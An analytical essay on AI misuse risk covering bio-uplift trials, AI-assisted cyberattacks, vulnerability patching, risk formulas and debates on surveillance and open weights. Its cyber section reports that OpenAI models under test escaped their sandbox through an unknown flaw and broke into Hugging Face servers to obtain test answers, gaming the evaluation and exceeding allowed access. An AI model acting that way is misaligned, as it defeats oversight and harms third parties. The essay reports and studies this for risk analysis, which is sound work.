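To test Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had specialists develop catastrophic scenarios using a version of the model with its refusals removed. They then rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). No specialist gave it a 4, and the biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields.

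The model also made scale errors of up to a factor of ten and gave figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge it tended to catch such errors, while others carried them into later steps. If this holds generally, the same model helps a trained attacker more than an untrained one.

Anthropic also ran a planning exercise with a harmless aim, protecting a crop from an imagined engineered disease. Five biologists with doctorates, two of whom specialised in plant disease, each worked with an expert on AI models for 16 hours. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the others, and one team without a specialist beat a specialist team on every measure.

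This is the more worrying result for misuse, because it suggests that AI can help trained people work well outside their own field. But there were only five teams, and none worked without AI for comparison. Seven of the nine participants who gave a view thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but the study didn't test this.

The next version, Mythos 5.2, came out in November 2026. In its system card, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic reports that no plan from a similar exercise has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The graders estimated that the work participants did in 16 hours with the model would take 15 working days without it, up from 8.4 for another recent model, Claude Opus 5.5. AI seems to be making trained people much faster without yet making their plans workable. Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews these reports, doubts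 that this kind of exercise would give warning before that changes.

Anthropic distinguishes two dangers. The first is a model that significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known weapon. Anthropic finds it hard to say whether Mythos 5.1 can do this, so it applies safeguards as though it can. The second is a model that could replace the few leading specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5.1 cannot do this.

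OpenAI's models seem to be at a similar level. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the company rates both versions of its November 2026 model, GPT-6.2, "High" for biological and chemical capability. "High" is below the company's "Critical" level. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the stronger version as highly capable, but not distinctly better at biology than earlier models.

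Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's descriptions of several newer tests that concern research more than textbook knowledge. In one, the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished results from academics. In another, it completes as much as it can of a simulated laboratory project on harmless organisms. These tests are closer to what an agent might do by itself, but they do not measure how much more a person could achieve with its help.

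### Whom to measure

Researchers disagree about whether novices or trained people deserve more attention. The main argument for focusing on novices is that there are far more of them. Suppose that one American in a million would kill millions if they could, whatever their education. The country would have more than 300 such people, but probably none among its few hundred thousand biologists with doctorates. If AI gave novices even a small chance of success, they could become the larger danger.

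Trained people need less help and are better at using it, so they should reach a dangerous level first. Anyone who waits for novices to succeed in a trial may learn of the danger years late. The two most serious past cases, Aum and the anthrax letters, also involved trained scientists. People with a first degree in biology fall between novices and trained scientists. They far outnumber those with doctorates and are much better prepared than the Active Site participants. They seem the most important group to study next, and they are similar to the people described in Anthropic's first threshold.

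Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial as large as Active Site's with people who already have this training. Such trials are hard to run, partly because experts are harder to recruit than students. METR adds that success is harder to define when the work is new and that dangerous research needs closer oversight. Experts also differ greatly in skill, so it is hard to form two equal groups. Researchers could avoid this problem by comparing each expert's work with and without AI on similar tasks.

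Without such a trial, the claim that agents would give people who want to kill the means they now lack is only partly supported. AI has clearly made expert knowledge easier to get, and it probably helps novices a little with lab work. It very likely helps trained people more than novices, but no one knows how much it adds to their ability to make a weapon.

Evidence of this kind also tends to arrive late. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and companies launched four leading models while the participants were still at work. METR proposes a large trial about every six months, with quicker tests for each new model in between. If a trial showed that a model was more dangerous than its provider had thought, the provider could tighten the safeguards. METR points out that this plan works only for releases that can be reversed, which rules out open-weight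 models.

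## What AI adds to computer attacks, and whether defenders keep up

Evidence about computer attacks is accumulating faster than evidence about biology because people already use agents in real computer attacks. Most break-ins start from a software flaw or from carelessness, such as leaving a password exposed. To use a flaw, an attacker needs an exploit, which makes the software do something its makers never intended, such as showing private files to a stranger. The makers can remove the flaw with a patch, a change to the code that users then install. Agents can now find flaws, build exploits and write patches. Giving a model only the defensive skills is hard because repairing a flaw requires understanding how an attacker would use it.

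### What agents can do

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on simulated computer networks. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second simulation, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. By December, two models had solved the institute's hardest simulation, which has no planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

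In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into a real company by themselves, which might be harder than attacking a simulation. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of problems that measures skill at exploiting flaws (OpenAI, 2026). To see their full ability, it had weakened their refusals and left off the usual classifiers. The models were supposed to stay inside an isolated test system, but they used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

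The models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. A monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. Hugging Face found no sign that the models had tampered with anything it offers to the public.

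The attack on Hugging Face shows what a malicious person might do with a similar model without safeguards, although it was not itself human misuse, since nobody told the models to attack. That person could not easily have repeated the attack that summer, because the model that did most of it was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI also says the models used a lot of computing power just to get online. Neither obstacle is likely to last, given how quickly public models have caught up with unreleased ones.

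### Criminals and state-backed groups

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and demand money for it. That November it reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude to target about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) calls this the first large espionage campaign in which AI did almost all the work. It also says that by mid-August 2026 suspected Chinese state actors had "reportedly" used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country. Booz Allen is a defence contractor with a commercial interest in the subject.

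A provider sees only what happens on its own models, so these cases are a minimum. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has a wider view because it hears from victims. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September, across several sectors. The attackers use software that security professionals wrote to test their own defences. They combine it with cheap open-weight models or with access to hosted models bought from illegal resellers.

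The NCSC says that none of the weaknesses these tools exploit are new, and that the tools give a typical attacker no ability they would otherwise lack. Attackers gain speed, persistence and lower costs. In biology, people fear a different kind of uplift, in which AI supplies a skill that a novice lacks and can't easily buy. Still, lower costs matter a great deal for individuals. The criminal in the 2025 case could attack 17 organisations partly because an agent did work that would once have taken a team.

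### What decides the balance

In software, the offence–defence balance depends mainly on time. Both sides search the same code, so a better model helps both find the same flaws. Suppose a defender finds a flaw *H* days before an attacker does, takes *F* days to write a patch, and needs another *U* days to get it onto a particular computer. The attacker can then use the flaw against that computer for

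*F* + *U* − *H* days,

or not at all if *H* is at least as large as *F* + *U*. If both sides find the flaw on the same day, and the patch takes 14 days to write and 30 to install, the computer is exposed for 44 days. A 60-day head start would close the gap entirely. A model that only makes searching faster, and that both sides get at once, doesn't shorten the 44 days at all.

Finding flaws faster may make computers less secure for a while. Attackers can't exploit a flaw that nobody knows about. If a new model lets everyone find thousands of old flaws in a month, all of those flaws become exploitable at about the same time, while people still write and install patches at their usual pace.

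In the long run, though, software defenders have an advantage over people fighting a disease. They can fix a flaw once and send the patch to every user, and code that nobody changes should eventually run out of flaws. Developers can also search new code for flaws before they release it. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic predicts that models like Mythos Preview will eventually make software far more secure for this reason, after a dangerous period in which people find flaws faster than they patch them.

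Old systems are the main exception. Some hospitals and factories run equipment whose makers no longer update it, so *U* is effectively infinite. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, blames decades in which "we have collectively got away with tech on the cheap" (quoted in Constantin 2026, *NCSC annual review*).

Dave Chismon, a senior technical officer at the NCSC, thinks AI also favours attackers because attacks are easier to automate than defence. Martin (2026) summarises his argument in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacking agent gets a clear signal, because an exploit either works or doesn't, and a failed attempt has few consequences. A defending agent has no such signal, and it works on live systems, where a bad patch or a wrong firewall rule can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. A person therefore has to approve each step, which slows the defence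 to human speed.

This seems right about installing patches in a bank or a hospital, but less so about writing them, since a developer can test a patch on a copy of the system before releasing it. Chismon himself recommends that organisations start with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise reports of new threats.

### A head start with Mythos Preview

In effect, Anthropic tried to increase *H*. It thought Mythos Preview was better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled people, and it knew of no safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. On 7 April 2026, it gave a group that grew to about 50 organisations access to the model instead of releasing it to the public. Anthropic (2026) named Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. The software developer Simon Willison, who was not a partner, wrote that the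 restriction sounded necessary (Willison, 2026).

By late May the partners had found more than ten thousand flaws that they or the model considered serious. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. The update made everyone who installed it safer, including people who had never used an AI model.

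Progress was much slower in open-source software, whose code is public and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic searched more than a thousand such projects itself. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the company's early counts of reports and patches, and Anthropic (2026) gives the later ones:

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
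| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

Nearly seven months after the launch, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them, and fewer than one in fifty of all those the models had flagged. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably covers only flaws already patched. The delay comes from the people who check and patch the flaws. Outside security firms check many of the findings before Anthropic reports them, although by November the company had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 findings to maintainers without that check. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down.

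Companies with paid staff did better. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security tool for business customers, they used a publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code. So having someone whose job is to fix flaws may matter more than having the best model.

Outsiders have doubts about the figures. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) objected in June, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Garrity (2026), who works for a security vendor, reported in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical in severity, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity also found that Anthropic's headline number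 of patches was about twice the number in its detailed ledger.

Most of the flaws seem to be real, since the outside firms confirmed 94% of the 6,376 they reviewed. But that figure includes flaws that other people had already reported and some that maintainers won't fix. The number of patches is a better measure of what the head start achieved, though it may be too low because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

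The first partners were mostly large technology companies. Few came from power, water, healthcare or communications until June, when Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools, so its 200 or so partners were at most about one in a thousand of that number. Everyone else had to use weaker models, although Anthropic lifted some of those models' restrictions for security professionals whose identity it had checked.

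Holding the model back also concentrated power. Anthropic decided which companies and countries could use it to inspect their software first, at least until the US government ordered it that June to suspend access to two later models. By November, Anthropic held a list of more than 30,000 possible flaws that it had not reported to anyone who could fix them. Whoever controlled or stole that list could probably break into a great many systems. A commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, raises concerns about dependence, since the UK will need the best AI tools to defend itself and will probably get them from private AI firms.

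The head start was also short. By the time Mythos Preview completed the first of AISI's simulations in 6 of 10 attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already done so in 3 of 10. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months.

### Which side is ahead

Through most of the autumn, defenders seemed to be doing better than many people had feared. In June, the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had warned that AI would transform computer attacks within months. By late September, software companies were issuing patches at record rates, and nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. According to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, there was still no comparable rise by early November in attacks using the newly discovered flaws. The maintainers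 of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month.

On 1 December, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Three weeks later, it reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks. The rise doesn't necessarily mean that more attacks succeed overall, because some attackers may have switched tools. The NCSC also has an interest in persuading organisations to take security seriously. But organisations in several sectors have reported such incidents, so its claim of a rise deserves some weight.

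Defenders are probably ahead of attackers on maintained software but behind on unmaintained software. Altman's claim that many good users will contain a few bad ones is therefore only partly right. Well-meaning people with good models can find flaws before criminals do, and their patches protect strangers, but an attacker needs only one computer that its owner forgot to update. The number of good users also matters less than Altman assumed, because a thousand more agents searching the same code mostly produce more reports for the same tired volunteers. Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* relays a warning that finding flaws can even make an organisation less secure if it has no process for fixing them.

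Giving everyone a capable AI agent could help more with installing patches than with finding flaws. A personal agent could update its user's phone, replace weak passwords and notice suspicious messages. Chismon's worry about automated mistakes is also less serious here, since losing a laptop for a day does far less harm than losing a hospital network for a day. Nobody seems to have measured how much protection personal agents would give.

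Hugging Face's experience during the July attack is the best evidence that defenders need agents they control. Its own AI-assisted monitoring spotted the intruders. Its staff then asked leading hosted models to analyse records of the attack, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The attacking models had no such restrictions. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers, which helped them work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Hugging Face says this is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and it isn't a decisive one, since providers could make exceptions for trusted defenders, as OpenAI did for Hugging Face afterwards. But a victim who has to apply for an exception during an attack may get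 it too late.

### Economic loss or mass death

Attacks on computers are already very expensive. The law firm Slaughter and May cites an estimate that a single attack on the British retailer Marks & Spencer cost more than £300 million. The attackers used ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays. Such attacks also occasionally contribute to deaths. After criminals disabled a London blood-testing company in June 2024, one of the hospitals it served concluded that a delayed test result had contributed to a patient's death.

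It is much harder to see how one person could kill thousands this way. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in hospitals, airlines and banks. Hospitals postponed operations and airlines cancelled thousands of flights, but there was no mass death, and most of the computers were working again within about a week. A deliberate attacker would try to prevent that recovery, so this is only partly reassuring. Still, staff can disconnect machines, restore backups and run some equipment by hand, whereas a contagious disease keeps spreading from people who have already caught it.

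The worst cases would involve physical systems. If an attack cut power or clean water to a large region for weeks, especially in winter, many people could die. Anthropic estimates that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people, although "affect" covers anything from losing a password to losing the water supply. To cause mass death, an attacker would probably have to hit many sites at once and keep them from recovering, or damage equipment that takes months to replace. The attacker would need to know about each site, and an agent might supply some of that knowledge.

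States are behind 75% of the attacks on British infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, which reports a speech by the NCSC's chief executive. States have had strong hacking teams for years without killing large numbers of people. That is only weak evidence about individuals, because fear of retaliation would not deter someone who wants everyone dead as it does a government. The speech also included a forecast that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old infrastructure systems at scale. If so, individuals could gain access to targets that mostly states have attacked until now.

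Past warnings of catastrophe have not come true, and a former head of the NCSC told Computer Weekly that there was a lot of hype about them. For the next few years, the most likely result of giving criminals capable agents is much more theft and disruption, with some deaths when hospitals or emergency services fail. An individual seems considerably less likely to kill on a mass scale through computers alone than with a pathogen. The case for restricting everyone's agents to prevent mass death is therefore weaker in computer security than in biology, even though computer attacks are far more common than biological ones.

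## How a rare motive becomes a large risk

Very few people want to kill on a mass scale, and most of them would probably fail even with a capable agent. But if a billion people have agents, even a tiny share of them can make many attempts. The number of successful attacks to expect in a year, *λ*, is

*λ* = *N* × *m* × *a* × *s*

where *N* is the number of people with access to a capable agent, *m* is the share of them who have the motive, *a* is the share of those who act on it in a given year, and *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds.

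To turn this into a probability, suppose that *n* people try in a year and each succeeds independently with probability *s*. The chance that they all fail is (1 − *s*)^*n*, which is close to *e*^(−*ns*) when *s* is small. Since *ns* equals *λ*, the chance of at least one success is about 1 − *e*^(−*λ*).

As an illustration, take a billion users, of whom one in a million has the motive. That makes 1,000 people. If one in a hundred of them acts each year, there are ten attempts a year. These inputs are not measurements, and ten attempts is more than twice the yearly number of known biological plots, but they show how much depends on the chance of success:

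| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected successes per year (*λ*) | At least one in a year | At least one in ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 10% |
| 1 in 50 | 0.2 | 18% | 86% |
| 1 in 2 | 5 | 99% | Almost certain |

In the second row, 49 of every 50 attackers fail, but the chance of a catastrophe is still almost one in five each year.

The formula multiplies its factors, so doubling any of them doubles *λ*, but some can change more than others. The number of users can grow only about eightfold from a billion before it includes everyone alive, while the chance of success rises twentyfold between the first two rows. AI mainly affects the chance of success, so that factor probably matters most for how the risk will change.

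Motive is the hardest factor to estimate. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives the example of ricin, a plant toxin. In the United States, public records imply about one incident every three years, but some specialists told him that more than ten people a year intend to use it. If they are right, estimates from public records are too low by a factor of thirty.

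### Where independence fails

The formula treats its factors as separate, but a better chance of success should also make more people willing to try. Righetti points out that someone who expects a year of work and a 1% chance of success is less likely to try than someone who expects three months and a 20% chance. Suppose an agent raises the chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50, and three times as many people act as a result. Then *λ* rises sixtyfold instead of twentyfold, and the yearly risk goes from 1% to 45%.

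Persistence has a similar effect. Drawing on past plots and a survey, Righetti estimates that about a third of the people who would spend a month on such a project would still be working on it after three months, and 8% after a year. An agent that cut a year's work to three months would therefore quadruple the number who reach the end, even if it made nobody more skilled.

Motive and skill may also be correlated. If Amodei is right that skilled people seldom want mass death, multiplying the averages for motive and skill overstates the present risk. Righetti assumes the opposite for biology. He thinks biologists with doctorates are about ten times as likely as other science graduates to try to cause mass death, partly because they know the option exists.

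Attackers aren't independent of one another either. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and about half of the attackers had no personal connection to a group. Suppose *λ* averages 0.2 successes a year over a decade, but imitation concentrates all the risk in one year. The chance of at least one success in the decade is still 86%, but that year has two expected successes, and hospitals might face a second epidemic during the first.

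Every attacker's success may also depend on the same unknown fact. Righetti gives a 40% chance that at least one known virus design could start an epidemic if released. If none could, everyone who copied a known design would fail, so on his estimate no number of attempts could raise the risk from known designs above 40%.

### Amateurs, experts and governments

In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) modelled a biological attack as a chain of steps that must all succeed. Powerful actors, such as governments, do better at each step, but there are far more weak ones. In the model, a powerful actor is still the most likely perpetrator unless the chain is short.

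Small chances shrink very quickly when multiplied, so each extra step reduces an amateur's chance of success far more than a state laboratory's. Suppose one laboratory passes each step 90% of the time, and 10,000 amateurs all try, each passing a step 30% of the time. With ten steps, the laboratory has a 35% chance of success, and the amateurs together can expect only 0.06 successes. With five steps, the laboratory's chance rises to 59% and the amateurs' expected successes rise to 24. An agent that takes over some of the steps could therefore move most of the danger from governments to amateurs.

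That result depends on the steps being about equally hard. If amateurs have one chance in 10,000 of completing a single step, perfect help with all the others can't raise their overall chance above one in 10,000. According to Montague (2023), Sandberg and Nelson acknowledged that one much harder step might overturn their conclusion about who is most dangerous. The risk from amateurs therefore depends most on how much an agent helps with the step they find hardest.

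Righetti makes a similar comparison with estimates for real populations. He considers individuals and groups of up to five who act without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation. His future scenario assumes that AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make an influenza virus within three months and helps them write satisfactory attack plans. The Active Site trial found no gain of that size, though it tested novices with mid-2025 models. Where two figures appear below, the second is for the future scenario. The last row is the product of the others.

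| | Biologists with laboratory doctorates | Other science graduates | Everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People who could afford the equipment | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory | 20%, then 40% | 1%, then 11% | 0.1%, then 1% |
| Of those, could also get materials and avoid arrest | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03, then 0.06 | 0.01, then 0.02 |
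| Share of expected attacks | 74%, then 21% | 20%, then 61% | 7%, then 18% |

Trained biologists currently account for most of the risk in this model, although other people outnumber them by more than a thousand to one. In the future scenario, science graduates account for more of the risk than trained biologists do. Most of the change comes from people who already have some training, and much less comes from complete novices.

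Righetti gives a released virus a 20% chance of killing more than 10,000 people. On that assumption, the yearly chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six specialists and five skilled forecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimates were 0.1% and 0.6%. They had read his reasoning first, so their agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would be.

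Such models can easily go wrong. A US National Academies committee found that mathematical and statistical mistakes had corrupted the results of the government's 2006 bioterrorism risk assessment, and that its probability models were needlessly complicated. Righetti's model is simple enough for a reader to check, but its inputs are mostly judgement. His 90% range for the higher figure runs from 0.15% to about 13% a year.

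### What forecasters expect

Another approach is to ask people for the final probability. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Over ten years, those rates imply chances of about 3% and 14%.

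Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but when the researchers then tested OpenAI's o3, it had already done so. This suggests that the experts underestimated how fast AI would improve. It doesn't mean that the risk is now 1.5%, because they were probably assuming that an AI with such a score would give novices much more practical help than novices got in the Active Site trial.

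The survey's most encouraging finding is that safeguards could bring the risk back down to about 0.4%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the conditions for that estimate. The estimate starts from a different scenario, in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza and the median risk was 1.25%. The safeguards included mandatory screening of customers and orders by companies that make DNA, and measures against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards forbid. They also included a requirement that the most capable models keep their weights closed, so the experts' estimate assumes a ban on the kind of model that people could fully own.

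The institute ran another survey, of 77 forecasters and experts, around the Active Site trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast for a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after respondents learned how little AI had helped in the trial. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their forecasts, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The forecasts included laboratory accidents, so not all of this risk comes from malice.

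Participants also said that if a trial with better models found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, they would raise their forecasts, to a median of 0.7%. That increase is much less than fivefold, which makes sense if most of the risk comes from accidents and from people who don't need AI's help. They expected only 7% of novices to succeed with AI if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Those forecasts may be too low, since the earlier group badly misjudged the speed of progress.

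The middle half of the first forecasts in this survey ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range, so the median alone doesn't show how much the forecasters disagreed. They disagreed much less after seeing the trial's results and each other's forecasts, although people can also converge on a wrong answer.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

All the median forecasts imply a *λ* far below one, but Nick Bostrom worries about a technology that would push it far above one. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, he imagines a world where anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, metal and a battery.

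His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or the loss of more than half of the world economy for over a decade. The world is semi-anarchic because states can't reliably stop individuals from acting in secret, nothing reliably makes states cooperate, and people have very diverse motives. Some people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

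A technology that is hard to use can still pose a large risk if a single success is destructive enough. Suppose five moderately skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb. Bostrom thinks most cities might survive. But if the same team could instead spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions after one release, he expects civilisation would probably last only a few years.

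Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, whereas in the formula halving *m* halves *λ*. His figure is smaller because he assumes we don't know how destructive the technology will be. Devastation might take one attacker or thousands, and he treats each power of ten as about equally likely. If the possibilities cover four powers of ten, halving the number of attackers prevents devastation in only about 8% of cases, those where the full number would have been enough but half would not.

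How effective safeguards must be depends on *λ*. When *λ* is 0.01, a safeguard that stops 90% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed removes about 90% of the risk. When *λ* is 5, the same safeguard leaves a 39% chance of catastrophe every year, and reducing that chance to 1% would require stopping 99.8% of those attacks. Imperfect safeguards are therefore well worth having in the first case but far from enough in the second. Forecasts suggest that the next few years will be like the first case.

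The second situation is the one in which preventing catastrophe most clearly requires concentrated power. Bostrom thinks a general solution would need policing that could stop almost anyone from preparing mass destruction, and global governance that could make every state carry it out. A country that refused because its constitution protects privacy would endanger all the others. He describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears cameras and microphones, AI checks the recordings, and officials intervene when something looks suspicious. It would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of the world's output. The system would only have to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns, but it would have to watch everything people do to find them.

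Bostrom considers the truth of his hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He warns that such surveillance could protect despots, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never let people try an alternative. He leaves open whether the benefits would outweigh these dangers.

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson replied that he had yet to see any data showing that individuals and small groups are becoming able to do more damage. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that one person working alone can't kill more people than someone could 2,000 years ago, and Sandberg, who had looked for a strong trend and not found one. This is a good reason to doubt that mass murder is steadily getting easier, but it is weaker evidence against a sudden jump, because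 no lone attacker has yet had a weapon that spreads by itself.

Hanson also doubts that extreme scenarios are a good basis for policy. He thinks it may be very hard to weigh one unlikely disaster against another, such as a lone killer with a plague, which would justify more government, against a permanent world tyranny, which would justify less. This objection seems stronger than the one about trends. Bostrom mentions the dangers of tyranny but never estimates them, so his argument cannot show that the panopticon would make people safer overall.

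The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, points out that the apocalyptic residual isn't a fixed group. He suggests that totalitarianism creates a significant part of it. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who comes to despise humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death, and invites aliens to invade. If he is right, surveillance that lowers the chance of a successful attack could also increase the number of people with the motive. A system that halved the chance of success but doubled the number of people with the motive would leave the risk unchanged. A novel is poor evidence of how large this effect might be, but the possibility is a reason not to assume that more control always means less risk.

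Ćirković also wants researchers to map possible technologies in advance so that society can avoid the dangerous ones. The same map could help someone who is looking for a black ball.

### Would small attacks come first?

In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), Scott Alexander argued, roughly, that governments can wait for a clear warning if the risk is low now but could rise. Before AI makes bioterrorism a thousand times more effective, he says, it will make it twice as effective. He expects that someone who would have killed one person by mailing anthrax will kill two, and that the government will panic and impose bans long before anyone can wipe out a town. He thinks the public hates preparing for disasters but readily reacts, or overreacts, once they begin. So he would rather save political effort for dangers that may give no warning, such as a superintelligent AI that hides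 its plans.

He concedes that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the twofold and the thousandfold improvement. The earlier arithmetic can show how serious this problem is. Suppose that warning attacks occur at random at a rate of *w* per year, that *T* years pass between the two improvements, and that governments need *D* years to respond. The chance of a warning in time is

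1 − *e*^(−*w*(*T* − *D*))

as long as *T* is greater than *D*. With one warning attack every five years, a three-year interval and a one-year response, the chance is only 33%. If the interval were ten years, it would be 83%.

Alexander replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier. This could make his argument work, since one warning attack a year raises the chance in the three-year case to 86%. But if AI improves so quickly that the interval is shorter than the response, even frequent attacks won't help. He also expects hacking to get people's attention first. That warning is much more likely, because criminals already use agents to attack computers, but governments might respond with rules that cover only hacking and not biology.

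Alexander doesn't discuss the problem that harm from contagious diseases need not grow in small steps. Suppose each infected person infects *r* others on average. If *r* is below one, an outbreak that starts with one person reaches 1/(1 − *r*) cases on average, which is two cases when *r* is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. Once *r* is above one, the outbreak can grow until immunity or countermeasures stop it. A slightly more contagious pathogen could therefore kill millions where the last one killed a handful. An anthrax attack might still give a warning, but only if it came before an attack with a contagious pathogen.

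Governments also might not react to a small attack. Two of Alexander's examples, 9/11 and COVID, were much larger, killing thousands and millions of people respectively. The anthrax letters of 2001 support him better, since they killed five people and the United States then greatly increased its biodefence spending, although 9/11 had just made everyone more fearful. But Bostrom notes that decades of openly acknowledged fear of nuclear war led to only limited disarmament, and the Palm Springs bomber's use of an AI application did not lead to a ban on such models.

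A ban would also leave people with the open-weight models they had already downloaded. That might be tolerable if the ban came early enough, because those models would be about as dangerous as the ones that prompted it, and few people could afford to improve them much. If the ban came late, the downloaded models could already be capable enough for someone to cause a catastrophe with them.

Waiting until after an attack to add safeguards is also risky for people who fear concentrated power. Alexander expects the government to "ban everything" after the first deaths. Bostrom thinks that if terrorists had destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. A frightened government is unlikely to choose narrow limits, so anyone who wants agents to stay widely available has a reason to support modest safeguards before the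 first attack.

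## Safeguards in hosted agents and who controls them

The provider of a hosted model can check a request several times before the user gets an answer. Suppose a pharmacologist asks her agent to redesign a toxin from snake venom as a drug for high blood pressure. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a common blood pressure drug that came from research on venom components that make blood pressure crash. A poisoner might ask for nearly the same thing, and no one can reliably tell the pharmacologist from the poisoner based on a single request.

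### From request to refusal

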